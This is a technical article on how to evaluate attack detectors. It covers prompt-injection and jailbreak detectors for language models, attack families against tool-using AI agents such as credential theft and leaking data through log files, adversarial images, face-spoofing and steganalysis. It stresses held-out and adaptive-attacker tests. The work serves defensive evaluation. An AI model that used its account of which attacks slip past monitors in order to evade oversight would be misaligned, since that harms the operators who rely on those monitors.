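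The AUC was 99.6% with an ordinary five-fold split, in which every dataset appears in both training and scoring. It fell 8.4 points to 91.2% when each dataset was left out in turn, so the share of hostile–harmless pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The single figure covers very different results. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

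| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless email) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

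The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row shows false alarms, because that dataset contains no attacks. The detector flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails when office email was left out of its training data, compared with 0.8% when it was included. An evaluator who held out only attacks would have missed this increase.

The detector probably learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them is enough to classify its prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the same internal signals named the right dataset 89% of the time. But single-class datasets cannot fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts.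 Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts from a related detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard methods for making a detector less dependent on its data sources did not close the gap.

The 91.2% is also hard to interpret because it pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.4 from one need not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The AUC within a single left-out dataset avoids this problem, and it ranged from 65.5% to 99.4% across the mixed datasets. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. When Fomin set the threshold for 3% false positives on the left-out harmless datasets, the detector caught between 54% and 88% of attacks, depending on the category. At 0.4% false positives, it caught between 12% and 46%.

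#### A missing dataset is not always a missing attack

When Fomin's main test leaves one jailbreak dataset out of the training data, others remain, so the test measures the effect of a new source more than that of a new attack family. A second test left out whole categories, which is closer to a held-out attack as defined here. The pooled AUC fell by a further 2.8 points.

Detection of plainly harmful requests fell furthest, from 71% to 45%, because the two datasets in that category are similar and the detector had still trained on one when only the other was left out. False alarms on the five harmless datasets rose from 5.8% to 9.5% when all five were left out together. Detection of jailbreaks and planted instructions fell by only about one point each. On one dataset of planted instructions, accuracy rose by almost ten points when the related datasets were also left out, so training on similar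 data does not always help.

The held-out results are slightly too good for two reasons. First, about 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, have an exact copy in another dataset, so a copy can stay in the training data when a dataset is held out. Fomin expects the gap to widen without these duplicates. Second, for the models other than Llama, Fomin used held-out accuracy to choose which layer's signals the detector reads. This choice can greatly affect accuracy. On Llama, the detector got 63% of the BIPIA dataset right when it read the last layer and 7% when it read a middle layer.

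### Seven families of attack on AI agents

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* holds out attack families in the stricter sense. Its dataset contains 4,047 recorded sessions of an AI agent using tools, sometimes under attack. The researchers sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics, such as reading a password file or writing stolen data to a log, and grouped these into seven families using threat lists from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues security risks. One family contains all three mechanics for stealing credentials, so holding it out removes every version of that theft from the training data. Harmless sessions from the same hosts are removed too.

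The researchers tested ten detectors on the application's records (the tools on offer, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript), on the operating system's log of what the agent's programs did, and on both together. All ten did best with both in the five-fold mixed test, but only seven did in the held-out test. The highest held-out AUC, 92.2%, came from a fine-tuned language model that used only the system log. A builder who relied on the mixed test would have given that model both kinds of evidence and made it worse at detecting new attack families.

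| Detector | Evidence | AUC on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System log | 92.2% |
| TabPFN (pretrained model for tables) | Both | 87.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Both | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, given 14 labelled examples | Both | 81.0% |
| Falco (fixed rules) | System log | 57.2% |

Falco is a useful control because its rules are not learned from the sessions. Its AUC was 56.5% in the mixed test and 57.2% in the held-out test, so the held-out test does not appear to be harder for a detector that does not train on the sessions.

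The Qwen result needs a caveat because the prompt may have given the model a general description of the held-out attack family. The prompt's examples excluded that family, but the prompt also drew on OWASP's threat categories, which define the families. Language models are also originally trained on text about many published attacks, and an evaluator cannot remove that text from the training data.

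The scores also depend on the definition of an attack. A session counts as hostile only if the attack had its intended effect, and most sessions in which a planted attack failed count as harmless. When the researchers rescored seven detectors with all such sessions counted as hostile, AUCs fell by 8 to 18 points. The lower figures are more relevant to an operator who wants to find poisoned files before they do harm.

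Holding out families does not test whether a detector still works when the agent program changes. All the original sessions used one agent, so the researchers recorded 592 more with a different agent and tested the detectors on families they had been trained on. TabPFN's AUC was only 66.2%. The researchers traced the failure to a single feature that counts temporary files. The original agent created such files in every session, but the new one created none in 57% of its sessions.

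### Single-attack, multi-attack and cross-type tests

*NeuroTrace* detects altered images by recording which parts of an image classifier respond to an input and how they are connected. Its main experiments use three white-box attacks on the classifier and three black-box attacks, all on small photographs. In addition to single-attack and multi-attack tests, the researchers trained a detector on the white-box attacks and scored it on the black-box ones, then did the reverse.

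| Test | Attacks in training | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attack | The scored attack only | 99.5–100% | 89–99% |
| Multi-attack | All six | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-type | The three of the other type | 99.8–100% | 93–100% |

The cross-type detectors did about as well as the specialists, which is surprising because we would expect a detector to do worst on attacks it has never seen. More varied training data may be part of the reason, and the small size of the test may be another. Every cross-type percentage fits a test of 30 attacked and 30 harmless images. If that was the size, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%, and nobody could measure a 1% false-positive rate, because a single false alarm would already give a rate of 3.3%.

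The six attacks are also similar. All may change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 that many other studies allow. Such large changes probably leave similar traces whichever method produced them. A different kind of limit would be a harder test of transfer. In *Learning to Verify*, for example, switching from an L∞ to an L2 limit raised the bypass rate on small photographs from 57% to 96%.

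*NeuroTrace* reports higher detection rates than CIGA, an earlier detector, on all six attacks. But CIGA trains only on harmless inputs, so every attack is new to it. Three of the six *NeuroTrace* figures match the accuracy of the multi-attack detector, which trained on all six attacks, so the paper seems to be comparing known-attack results with held-out ones. A fair test would compare CIGA with the cross-type detectors on the same images.

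### The family an attacker would pick

If a share *w*ᵢ of attacks comes from family *i*, and the detector catches a share *p*ᵢ of that family, its overall detection rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. A plain mean of the *p*ᵢ sets all the *w*ᵢ equal. But attackers choose the *w*ᵢ, and an attacker who knows the detection rates will use only the family with the lowest rate.

The study of AI agents shows how much a mean can hide. These figures come from its mixed test, averaged over the ten detectors:

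| Evidence | Mean AUC over 12 mechanics | Lowest AUC | Mechanic with the lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application records | 79% | 59% | Leaking data through a log file |
| System log | 85% | 70% | Steering the agent's preferences |
| Both | 93% | 83% | Steering the agent's preferences |

Application records look moderately useful on average, but they barely reveal an attacker who copies stolen data into a log file, because neither the theft nor the copying appears in the transcript. Detectors that use the system log catch this attack with an AUC of 98%.

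Biometrics has a reporting rule for this problem. In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake finger, a mask or a photograph of another person's face. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing detectors of these attacks, requires a separate error rate for each type of fake, which it calls a species. To summarise performance against attackers with a given level of skill and resources, the evaluator reports the highest error rate among the species at that level instead of the mean. In the standard, APCER is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects.

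Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers*, give the economic argument for looking at the worst species. (They also swap the meanings of APCER and BPCER, so readers should check which error their tables show.) Their rational attacker sees how well the detector handles each species and picks the one with the highest pay-off,

*r*(1 − *p*) − *f p* − *c*,

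where *r* is the reward for success, *p* the detection rate, *f* the cost of failing and *c* the cost of making the fake. The attack is worth attempting only if *p* < (*r* − *c*)/(*r* + *f*).

Suppose *r* is 100 and *f* is 50. Printed photographs cost nothing and the detector catches 60% of them, so their pay-off is 40 − 30 = 10. Silicone masks cost 50 each and the detector catches 30% of them, so their pay-off is 70 − 15 − 50 = 5. The attacker uses photographs, although masks are harder to detect. If the builder raises detection of photographs to 70%, their pay-off falls to −5 and the attacker switches to masks. To make both unprofitable, the detector must catch more than two-thirds of the photographs and more than one-third of the masks.

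Khodabakhsh and Akhtar had no data on costs, so they set *c* to zero for every species within the attacker's budget. The attacker then always picks the species with the lowest detection rate. This assumption is cautious and probably exaggerates the danger from fakes that need a make-up artist. They also suggest grouping attackers by budget. If 95% of attackers can afford only species that the detector catches at least 80% of the time, and the other 5% can also afford one that it catches 30% of the time, the expected detection rate is at least 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%.

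#### Thirteen ways to fake a face

The paper tested the idea on 660 videos of genuine faces and 966 videos of 13 attack species, leaving out one species at a time. The table compares an earlier detector, CDC, with the paper's one-class detector, which learns only from genuine faces. The figures are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of genuine faces flagged as attacks. Guessing gives 50%.

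| Species left out of training | CDC | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up to impersonate someone | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Paper mask | 5.9% | 23.9% |
| Transparent mask | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Make-up to hide one's identity | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Worst of the 13 species | 43.5% | 27.1% |

CDC had the lower error on at least ten of the 13 species, so its error would be lower on almost any average. An attacker who could choose among the species would wear make-up to hide their identity, and CDC would detect it little better than chance. Another earlier detector had an error of 72.3% on the same species, so it rated the make-up as more genuine than most real faces.

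A detector improves considerably when its training includes a few examples of a new attack species. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar trained a second detector on known attacks so that it concentrated on the hardest ones. Its worst error on a species left out of training was 33.5%. This fell to 18.3% with five example videos of each left-out species, and to 9.7% with half of all the videos. An operator can therefore gain a lot by collecting the first few cases of a new attack and retraining quickly.

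These figures still overstate the detectors' performance, because an equal error rate uses a separate threshold for each species, while a deployed detector has one threshold for all of them.

Sampling error works in the opposite direction. With about 74 videos per species, a detector that truly catches 80% of the videos of each of the 13 species would have a lowest measured rate of about 72% on average, just by chance. Picking the best of several detectors on one test sample creates the reverse problem. The remedy is similar, which is to find the worst species with half of the videos and measure its rate on the other half.

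### Several attacks on one input

Reporting the worst family still assumes that the attacker uses one method for every input. The *MEAD* rule, which credits a detector only if it catches every successful attack on an image, drops this assumption. It is equivalent to giving each image the score of its least suspicious version,

*S*(*x*) = min over *a* of *s*(*x*ₐ),

where *x*ₐ is the version made by attack *a*, and the minimum covers only the versions that fool the classifier. The evaluator can then calculate a detection rate or an AUC from *S* as usual.

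The effect depends on whether the attacks beat the detector on the same images. Granese and colleagues trained three detectors on one mild attack and tested them on many others, grouped by the type of limit on the changes. For each group they ran the attacks with four objectives, first separately and then together:

| Detector and limit | Measure | Four objectives separately | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
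| KD-BU, L1 | AUC | 70–74% | 51% |
| LID, L∞ | False positives at 95% detection | 51–80% | 91% |
| NSS, L∞ | False positives at 95% detection | 40–60% | 62% |

An L1 limit caps the sum of all the changes to an image. KD-BU, which measures how far an image lies from familiar ones, looked weak but usable against each objective alone. It was no better than guessing against all four combined, evidently because different objectives beat it on different images. NSS, which relies on statistical regularities of natural photographs, did almost as well on the combined test as against the hardest single objective.

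Adding attacks makes the test harder, so simultaneous scores are comparable only if they use the same list of attacks. At some strengths, the L∞ group combines four attack methods while the other groups have only one, and Granese and colleagues give this as one reason its attacks are harder to detect. Evaluators should therefore publish the list of attacks with the score.

The rule also gives attackers an advantage that a threat model has to justify. The attackers in these tests know nothing about the detector, so they can't tell which of four versions will get past it, but the rule scores them as if they had chosen the right one. That is reasonable if attackers can send all four versions at no risk. If the first alarm gets them blocked, they have to guess, and the average over the four attacks is closer to what they would achieve.

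### Attacks that nobody aimed at the detector

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar divide possible attacks into three sets: known attacks, unknown attacks, and "anti-forensic" attacks designed around the weaknesses of a particular detector. A known-attack run measures performance on the first set. For the second, they use the lowest detection rate across all the leave-one-out tests, which they call a rough estimate. They have no estimate for the third and leave it outside their study.

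A held-out attack is unfamiliar to the detector, but its maker never saw the detector's scores and had no reason to lower them, so whether it evades the detector is partly luck. An attacker with access to the detector can keep adjusting an input until its score drops below the threshold, and testing on more held-out families does not reproduce that search. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap between ordinary and held-out results may still fail against someone who sets out to evade it, and *NeuroTrace* lists attacks on its own detector as future work.

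Theory offers little reassurance even about attacks from the second set. The later paper by Granese and colleagues, on combining ready-made detectors, bounds the error on a new attack:

error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + *d* + *b*,

where *b* measures any disagreement about which inputs count as hostile, and can be zero. The distance *d* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the new and the known attacks give to any one set of inputs. Suppose 60% of the new attack's outputs fall in a region that contains only 10% of the known ones. Then *d* is at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

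Held-out scores also come from different detectors than the one an operator installs. Leaving out each of ten attack families in turn produces ten detectors, each trained on the other nine. The operator will install an eleventh, trained on all ten, which leaves no held-out family to test it on. The test therefore evaluates the builder's method of making detectors. Scoring the installed detector on any permitted attack would give a strict upper bound on its worst-case rate, but a held-out score does not.

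An outside organiser can make the held-out test more realistic by keeping some attacks secret until the builders have submitted their final detectors. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar report that in Facebook's contest to detect faked videos, the best entry caught only 65% on unknown forgery methods. An operator can run a slower version of the same test by freezing a copy of the installed detector and scoring it on each new attack family that researchers publish.

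## Oracle runs: telling the detector which attack it faces

In a known-attack run, a detector has to catch each attack without knowing which one it faces. An oracle run removes that difficulty. The builder makes a specialist detector for every attack and strength, and the evaluator uses the right one each time:

1. List the cases. A case is one attack family at one strength, such as "adds ten words".
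2. Train a specialist for each case on separate examples of it, and set its threshold on harmless inputs. All the specialists need the same false-positive rate.
3. Generate fresh examples of each case from starting inputs that the builder has not used.
4. Score each specialist on its own case only.
5. Average the results with stated weights, and print the separate rates beside the average.

If case *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of attacks, the oracle rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*u*(*D*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ), where *u*(*D*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ) is the detection rate of specialist *D*ᵢ on its own case *A*ᵢ. The weights should be chosen carefully, because strong attacks are often easy for their specialists to catch, and a list with many of them inflates the average.

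In an oracle run, the builder knows the attack's name and strength but has never seen the scored inputs. If the builder has used those inputs, it is a train-on-test run. This can happen by accident, for example when an evaluator tries five specialist detectors on the scored inputs and keeps the best one for each case. The evaluator should make that choice using separate tuning data.

### What a clairvoyant analyst knows

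The clairvoyant scenario in steganalysis is a test of this kind. Someone hides a message in an ordinary image, called the cover, by changing it slightly to produce a stego image. The analyst knows the embedding algorithm, the message size and the image source, but not the key, which controls the algorithm's random choices when placing the changes.

With this knowledge, the analyst can make as much training data as she wants. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to hide random data in clean images using the same algorithm and rate but a different random key.

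*Image Steganography based on Style Transfer* (2022), which hides messages with a neural network, grades the analyst's knowledge more finely. Its analysts are "ignorant", "knowledgeable" or "omniscient", depending on what they know about which saved version of the network made the images, and only the omniscient analyst's test is an oracle test.

Steganalysts usually report the total error, which is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of stego images the detector misses. Guessing gives a total error of 50%. A detector with a total error of 10% can have a false-positive rate of 10%, which few operators could tolerate.

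The experiments in *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* show why the key has to stay secret. When the hider used one key for every image, a neural network had a total error of 7.4%. With a new key for each image, the error was 45.3%, and a larger network reduced it only to 38.1%. Reusing the key put the changes in much the same places in every image, and the network could learn those places. According to the paper, this mistake is easy to make with a downloadable version of S-UNIWARD, the embedding algorithm in the test. An evaluator who makes it will overrate the detector, because the low error comes from a fault in the test software.

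### The cost of a wrong assumption

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, use two measures that separate a hard attack from a badly informed analyst. The intrinsic difficulty is the error when the training and test data match. The regret is the rise in error when they do not:

regret = error(trained on *S*, tested on *T*) − error(trained on *T*, tested on *T*).

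Both terms use the same test data *T*, and it is easy to compare errors on different data by mistake. In *Using contrastive learning to improve the performance of steganalysis schemes*, Ren, Liu and Wang (2021) trained a network called KeNet on images made with WOW, one of several embedding algorithms that concentrate changes in the parts of a picture where they are hard to notice. Its error was 11.0% on WOW and 38.3% on another algorithm, HUGO. Part of that 27.3-point difference arises because HUGO is harder to detect, and even a KeNet trained on HUGO had an error of 17.4%. Training on WOW instead of HUGO therefore raised the error on HUGO by 20.9 points.

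| Algorithm in the test images | Error, trained on the same algorithm | Error, trained on WOW | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGO | 17.4% | 38.3% | 20.9 |
| MiPOD | 15.8% | 28.9% | 13.1 |
| S-UNIWARD | 9.7% | 20.5% | 10.8 |

All the messages in the table were 0.4 bits per pixel. The mistake raised the error about as much in the other direction, by 20.8 points to 31.8% for a network trained on HUGO and tested on WOW. Ren and colleagues' training method reduced the errors in the "trained on WOW" column by at most 1.4 points.

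Message size matters even when the analyst knows it. Halving the message to 0.2 bits per pixel doubled KeNet's matched error on S-UNIWARD, from 9.7% to 19.4%. *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* tests what happens when the analyst has the size wrong. These results are for an older algorithm, nsF5:

| Message size in training | Message size in the test | AUC | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
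| 0.1 | 0.05 | 78.6% | 28.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 77.2% | 32.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 66.6% | 39.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 54.1% | 47.2% |

The paper concludes that an analyst who doesn't know the message size should train on large messages. That advice may be good, but these figures support it only weakly. The study includes no run that trains on nsF5 alone and tests on nsF5 at the same size, so nobody can calculate the regret. Cutting the message to a tenth of its size also barely affected detection, which is odd. When the same kind of detector was tested on J-UNIWARD, an algorithm it had not trained on, its AUC even rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.0%, as the message shrank from 0.05 to 0.005. Something other than the message probably separated the two sets of images.

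A wrong assumption about the image source can harm detection just as much. In the study of reused keys, a conventional detector built on hand-designed image statistics had an error of 24.7% on images from the cameras it was trained on and 48.3% on images from other cameras.

Detectors have improved a great deal since these studies, but they still do poorly on data unlike their training data. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve methods of hiding harmful pictures or text. With matched training data, the two best detectors were nearly perfect on hidden pictures, but the paper reports that performance collapses on unfamiliar image collections and hiding methods. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) likewise found that existing detectors were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when the test images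 came from a different dataset.

To find the cause of such a collapse, evaluators should change one thing at a time. *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026) trains detectors on high-resolution video with two embedding algorithms and tests them on low-resolution video with two different ones. The test is realistic, but it can't separate the loss caused by the new algorithms from the loss caused by the lower resolution.

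### A game over one parameter

Telling the analyst the strength of the attack gives them an advantage when the hider can choose that strength. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice as a game. The hider starts from S-UNIWARD and has a copy of a neural-network detector trained on ordinary S-UNIWARD images. In a fraction β of the pixels, his algorithm favours whichever change, up or down, makes the copied detector less likely to flag the image. At β = 0, the method is ordinary S-UNIWARD.

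The analyst knows this method but not β. She guesses a value and trains a new detector on images made with it. Both players choose from 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Shi and colleagues trained a detector for each value and tested it against all 21, which gave a grid of 441 error rates.

The hider wants the analyst to miss his images and doesn't care about false alarms, while the analyst wants a low total error. These aims are not exact opposites, but Shi and colleagues could still solve the problem as a zero-sum game. The hider's choice cannot change the false-positive rate of a detector that the analyst has already trained, so raising the miss rate also raises the total error.

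At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, both randomise. The hider uses β = 0 about 48% of the time, β = 0.05 about 14% and β = 0.75 about 38%. A small β leaves few unusual traces, and a large β fools detectors not trained for it. The analyst mostly uses the detector trained at β = 0.05.

| What the analyst knows and does | What the hider does | Total error |
|---|---|---|
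| Told β, uses the matching detector | Uses all 21 values equally often | 4.5% |
| Told β, uses the matching detector | Plays the equilibrium mixture | 13.8% |
| Told β, uses the matching detector | Picks the hardest value, 0.05 | 26.7% |
| Not told, randomises | Plays the equilibrium mixture | 30.8% |
| Not told, commits to the safest single detector | Responds to that detector | 37.8% |

(The 4.5% and 13.8% are weighted averages calculated from the published grid.)

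The first three rows are oracle results from the same 21 detectors and differ only in their weights. Equal weights give 4.5% because more than half of the 21 values produce strong attacks that a matching detector almost never misses. A strategic hider rarely uses most of these attacks.

Shi and colleagues call the 37.8% a worst-case solution and recommend the equilibrium because it lowers the error by 7 points. Much of that benefit depends on the coarse grid. When they added more values between 0 and 0.2, where the error changes fastest, the best single detector's error was 32.1%, compared with 29.0% at equilibrium. An analyst who can choose her training value precisely therefore gains only about 3 points by randomising.

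The 37.8% is also not a worst-case rate as defined here, because the hider chooses β in response to the analyst's detector but always aims his changes at the copy of the ordinary detector. He might do considerably better if he followed the gradient of the detector in use.

A hider can also do worse by being too cautious. If he commits to the single value with the best guaranteed result, he is guaranteed to escape only 31.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% at equilibrium. *Side-Informed Steganography for JPEG Images by Modeling Decompressed Images* (2022) found a more extreme example. A hider who planned for an all-knowing analyst, one who had even his private information about the image, produced messages that were extremely easy to detect. The paper calls assuming such an analyst a fundamental mistake.

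*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) continues this line of work with two detectors and four embedding algorithms. It reports the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, which is more useful to an operator than the total error, although 10% is still high.

### Reading the gap between oracle and known-attack scores

When the specialists do well and the general detector does badly on the same attacks, the general detector may have had a poor training mixture, or it may be unable to tell which attack it faces.

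In the 2019 game, a single detector trained on all 21 values in equal parts had an error of 26.0% against the equilibrium hider, 12.2 points more than the oracle's 13.8%. Training on the values in the analyst's equilibrium proportions reduced the error to 20.7% and the gap to 6.9 points. The detector's design and the number of training images stayed the same, so more than two-fifths of the original gap came from a poor training mixture. On the finer grid, the better mixture reduced the error by only 1.4 points. These are known-attack results, because the hider could not respond to the new detector.

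A builder who cannot find a good mixture can try to identify the attack first and then send the input to a specialist. The invented detectors from the comparison of the four settings show how accurate the identification has to be. The specialists D1 and D2 caught an average of 92.5% of the attacks they were built for and 45% of each other's. The general detector D3 caught 82.5%. If the identifier is right with probability *a*, and its mistakes are unrelated to how detectable an input is, routing beats D3 when

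92.5*a* + 45(1 − *a*) > 82.5,

so *a* has to exceed about 79%. The identifier will also route harmless inputs, and the evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate of the combined system again.

Abecidan and colleagues compared both approaches on photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. Their analyst knew the embedding algorithm, the message size and the JPEG compression settings, but not how the users had edited their pictures. She had eight training sets, each made with a different style of image processing. She could mix them, choose a specialist for each image, or choose one for the whole collection.

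| Camera | Error, trained on that user's photographs | Rise, mixture of eight | Rise, specialist per image | Rise, one specialist per collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 1% | 14 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| Nikon | 3% | 7 points | 0 points | 17 points |
| Canon | 1% | 36 points | 35 points | 48 points |

The matched errors of 1–3% show that the detector's features were good enough for all three users, though the messages were very large and shorter ones would probably be harder to find. On the Nikon photographs, choosing a specialist for each image removed the gap, so the mixture had caused it. On the Sony photographs, choosing specialists did worse than mixing, and on the Canon photographs every approach failed.

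In those failures, the analyst may have chosen the wrong specialist, or none of the eight may have been suitable. An evaluator can find out which by running all eight on labelled images from the same user. If one does well, the selection method failed, and if none does, the builder needs new training data. Abecidan and colleagues suspected a lack of suitable training sets and built a system that makes one for a given user. It uses 500 unlabelled photographs from the user to learn a filter that makes clean images resemble them. For detectors trained on the filtered images, the rise was 7–9 points for Sony and 24–27 for Canon, less than with any method in the table. For Nikon it was 6–9 points, so choosing a specialist for each image remained the better method there.

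An operator has no labels but can still look for signs of a wrong assumption. In *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies*, the analyst hides a new message in every suspect image and trains a second detector to distinguish images with one message from images with two. If the first detector classifies an image as clean but the second finds two messages in the altered copy, at least one of the detectors is wrong.

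A low oracle score points to a different problem. The detector did poorly even when told which attack it faced, so the builder should suspect its features or the type of model before trying new mixtures. The attack may still be detectable. *Stego Battlefield* gives an example with DeepMIH, which hides one picture inside another. The scores are F1, which combines the detection rate with precision and has a maximum of 1.

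| Detector | F1 on DeepMIH, matched training |
|---|---|
| ZhuNet | 0.323 |
| SRNet | 0.447 |
| SRM+EC (hand-designed features) | 0.588 |
| XuNet | 0.969 |
| SiaStegNet | 0.999 |

Half of the test images contained a hidden picture, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.667. Three of these detectors did worse, and an evaluator who had tried only those three might have concluded that DeepMIH was undetectable, but SiaStegNet detected it almost every time. Poor training, such as using too few examples or stopping too early, can also cause a low score. Trying a second kind of model is an easy precaution.

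### When the hider answers the specialist

A good oracle score means that a detector works well against the attack it was built for, but an attacker who knows about the detector has no reason to use that attack. In the 2019 game, the detector trained on ordinary S-UNIWARD missed 24.0% of ordinary S-UNIWARD images, with a total error of 20.9%. When the hider used a large β, the same detector missed 99.7% and its total error rose to 58.7%, which is worse than guessing.

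A specialist trained at β = 0.75 catches that strong attack with a total error of 0.2%. But it misses 99.8% of ordinary S-UNIWARD images, so the hider can defeat it by going back to his original method.

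## Train-on-test runs: deliberate ceilings and accidental leaks

What a train-on-test score means depends on how the builder used the output of the scored attack run.

| Use of the attack's output | Status | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the scored inputs themselves | An error in any claim about performance | How well this kind of model can fit these inputs |
| Choosing a threshold, model or training epoch by the labels of the scored inputs | An error unless the builder declares it as a ceiling | What the best candidate would have achieved on this sample if someone had known which to pick |
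| Retraining on other output of the same finished attack | A sound experiment if the builder declares it | Detection of this attack if the attacker carries on unchanged |

A detector trained on the same inputs it is scored on can get a perfect score even if the attack leaves no trace in them. A linear detector that reads 4,096 numbers per input can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 inputs, however they are labeled. An evaluator can check for this by refitting the detector with shuffled labels. If it fits those just as well, the original score is no evidence that the attack leaves a trace.

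Using test labels to choose a threshold gives the builder much less information than training on them, since a threshold is a single number. The result can still be useful if it is reported as a ceiling. If even the best threshold chosen this way misses half the attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate, a better calibration rule cannot help.

Retraining a detector on other output of the same attack is close to a known-attack run, except that the attack targets a detector no longer in use. D4 in the invented comparison of four detectors is an example.

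The word "ceiling" can also refer to ordinary known-attack results, not just train-on-test scores. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* uses it this way and treats its lower held-out score as the one that matters for deployment.

### Retraining after an attack

A deliberate run starts where a worst-case run ends:

1. Finish the attack on the frozen detector and record the detection rate.
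2. Group the attack's output by starting input, and put whole groups into one half or the other. Divide the harmless inputs in the same way.
3. Retrain the detector on one half. Set its threshold on separate harmless inputs, at the same false-positive rate as before.
4. Score the retrained detector on the unused half, and again on the older attacks that it used to catch.
5. Attack the retrained detector with at least as much effort as the first time.
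6. Report the detection rate after retraining and the rate after the attacker's reply, side by side.

Step 4 includes the older attacks because retraining can make a detector stop catching them. For example, the steganalysis detector trained on the strongest version of an attack missed nearly every ordinary hidden message.

Step 5 is easy to skip because the retrained detector already looks repaired. Athalye and colleagues compare running the final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data. By that analogy, the attacks that guided earlier repairs are development data, so success against them does not count as a test result.

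Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, ran both halves of this contest. Their target was a neural network trained on 250,000 clean JPEG images and the same images with messages hidden by J-UNIWARD, a standard embedding algorithm. The hider had access to the network's gradients and, like the hider in the 2019 game, favoured changes that made the network less likely to flag the image. He did this in only part of each image, enlarging that part in steps of 10% of the image until the network classified the result as clean.

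Tang and colleagues did this to a further 250,000 images, used 150,000 of them to retrain the detector and scored it on the other 100,000. These results are for messages of 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, the numbers in which a JPEG file stores its picture:

| Detector trained on | Hidden messages in the test | False positives | Missed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | Ordinary | 17.5% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
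| Ordinary messages | Attack on this detector | 17.5% | 99.6% | 58.5% |
| Output of that attack | Same attack, other images | 27.4% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| Output of that attack | New attack on a detector trained this way | 24.0% | 98.3% | 61.2% |

Retraining raised the detection rate from 0.4% to 75.8%, and the hider's response then lowered it to 1.7%. The 75.8% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the false-positive rate also rose by ten points. If the false-positive rate had been held at 17.5%, the detection rate would have recovered less.

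The last two rows describe two separately trained detectors. Tang and colleagues retrained one on a set of images to measure the recovery, and the other on a different set to provide the hider's next target. This doesn't change the conclusion here, but an evaluator who wants both numbers for one product should attack the same detector that produced the first.

They continued for five rounds. Whenever the hider moved last, the detector missed 98% to nearly 100% of his images, with no sign of his success declining over the rounds. The detector missed 23% to 26% whenever the analyst moved last. The analyst's total error fell from 25.8% in the first round to 23.2% in the fifth, which could be slow progress or just variation between training runs.

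Retraining also didn't restore the analyst's original accuracy. The retrained detector had an error of 25.8%, compared with 18.7% for a detector trained and tested on ordinary messages. Ordinary messages of 0.3 bits produce an error of about 25.8%, so the hider could send a third more data at the same risk.

#### An attacker who expects the retraining

How much retraining helps depends on how visible a trace the attack leaves. Tang and colleagues compared their hider, who made only as many adversarial changes as each image needed, with hiders who used a fixed share of every image:

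| Share of the image used for the attack | Missed by the attacked detector | Total error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Just enough for each image | 99.6% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 49.2% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 87.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 96.2% | 18.7% |

The hider who used half of every image fooled the original detector almost as often, but his attack gave him no advantage against the retrained one. A builder who tests retraining only against attacks that use this much of each image will overestimate how well retraining works.

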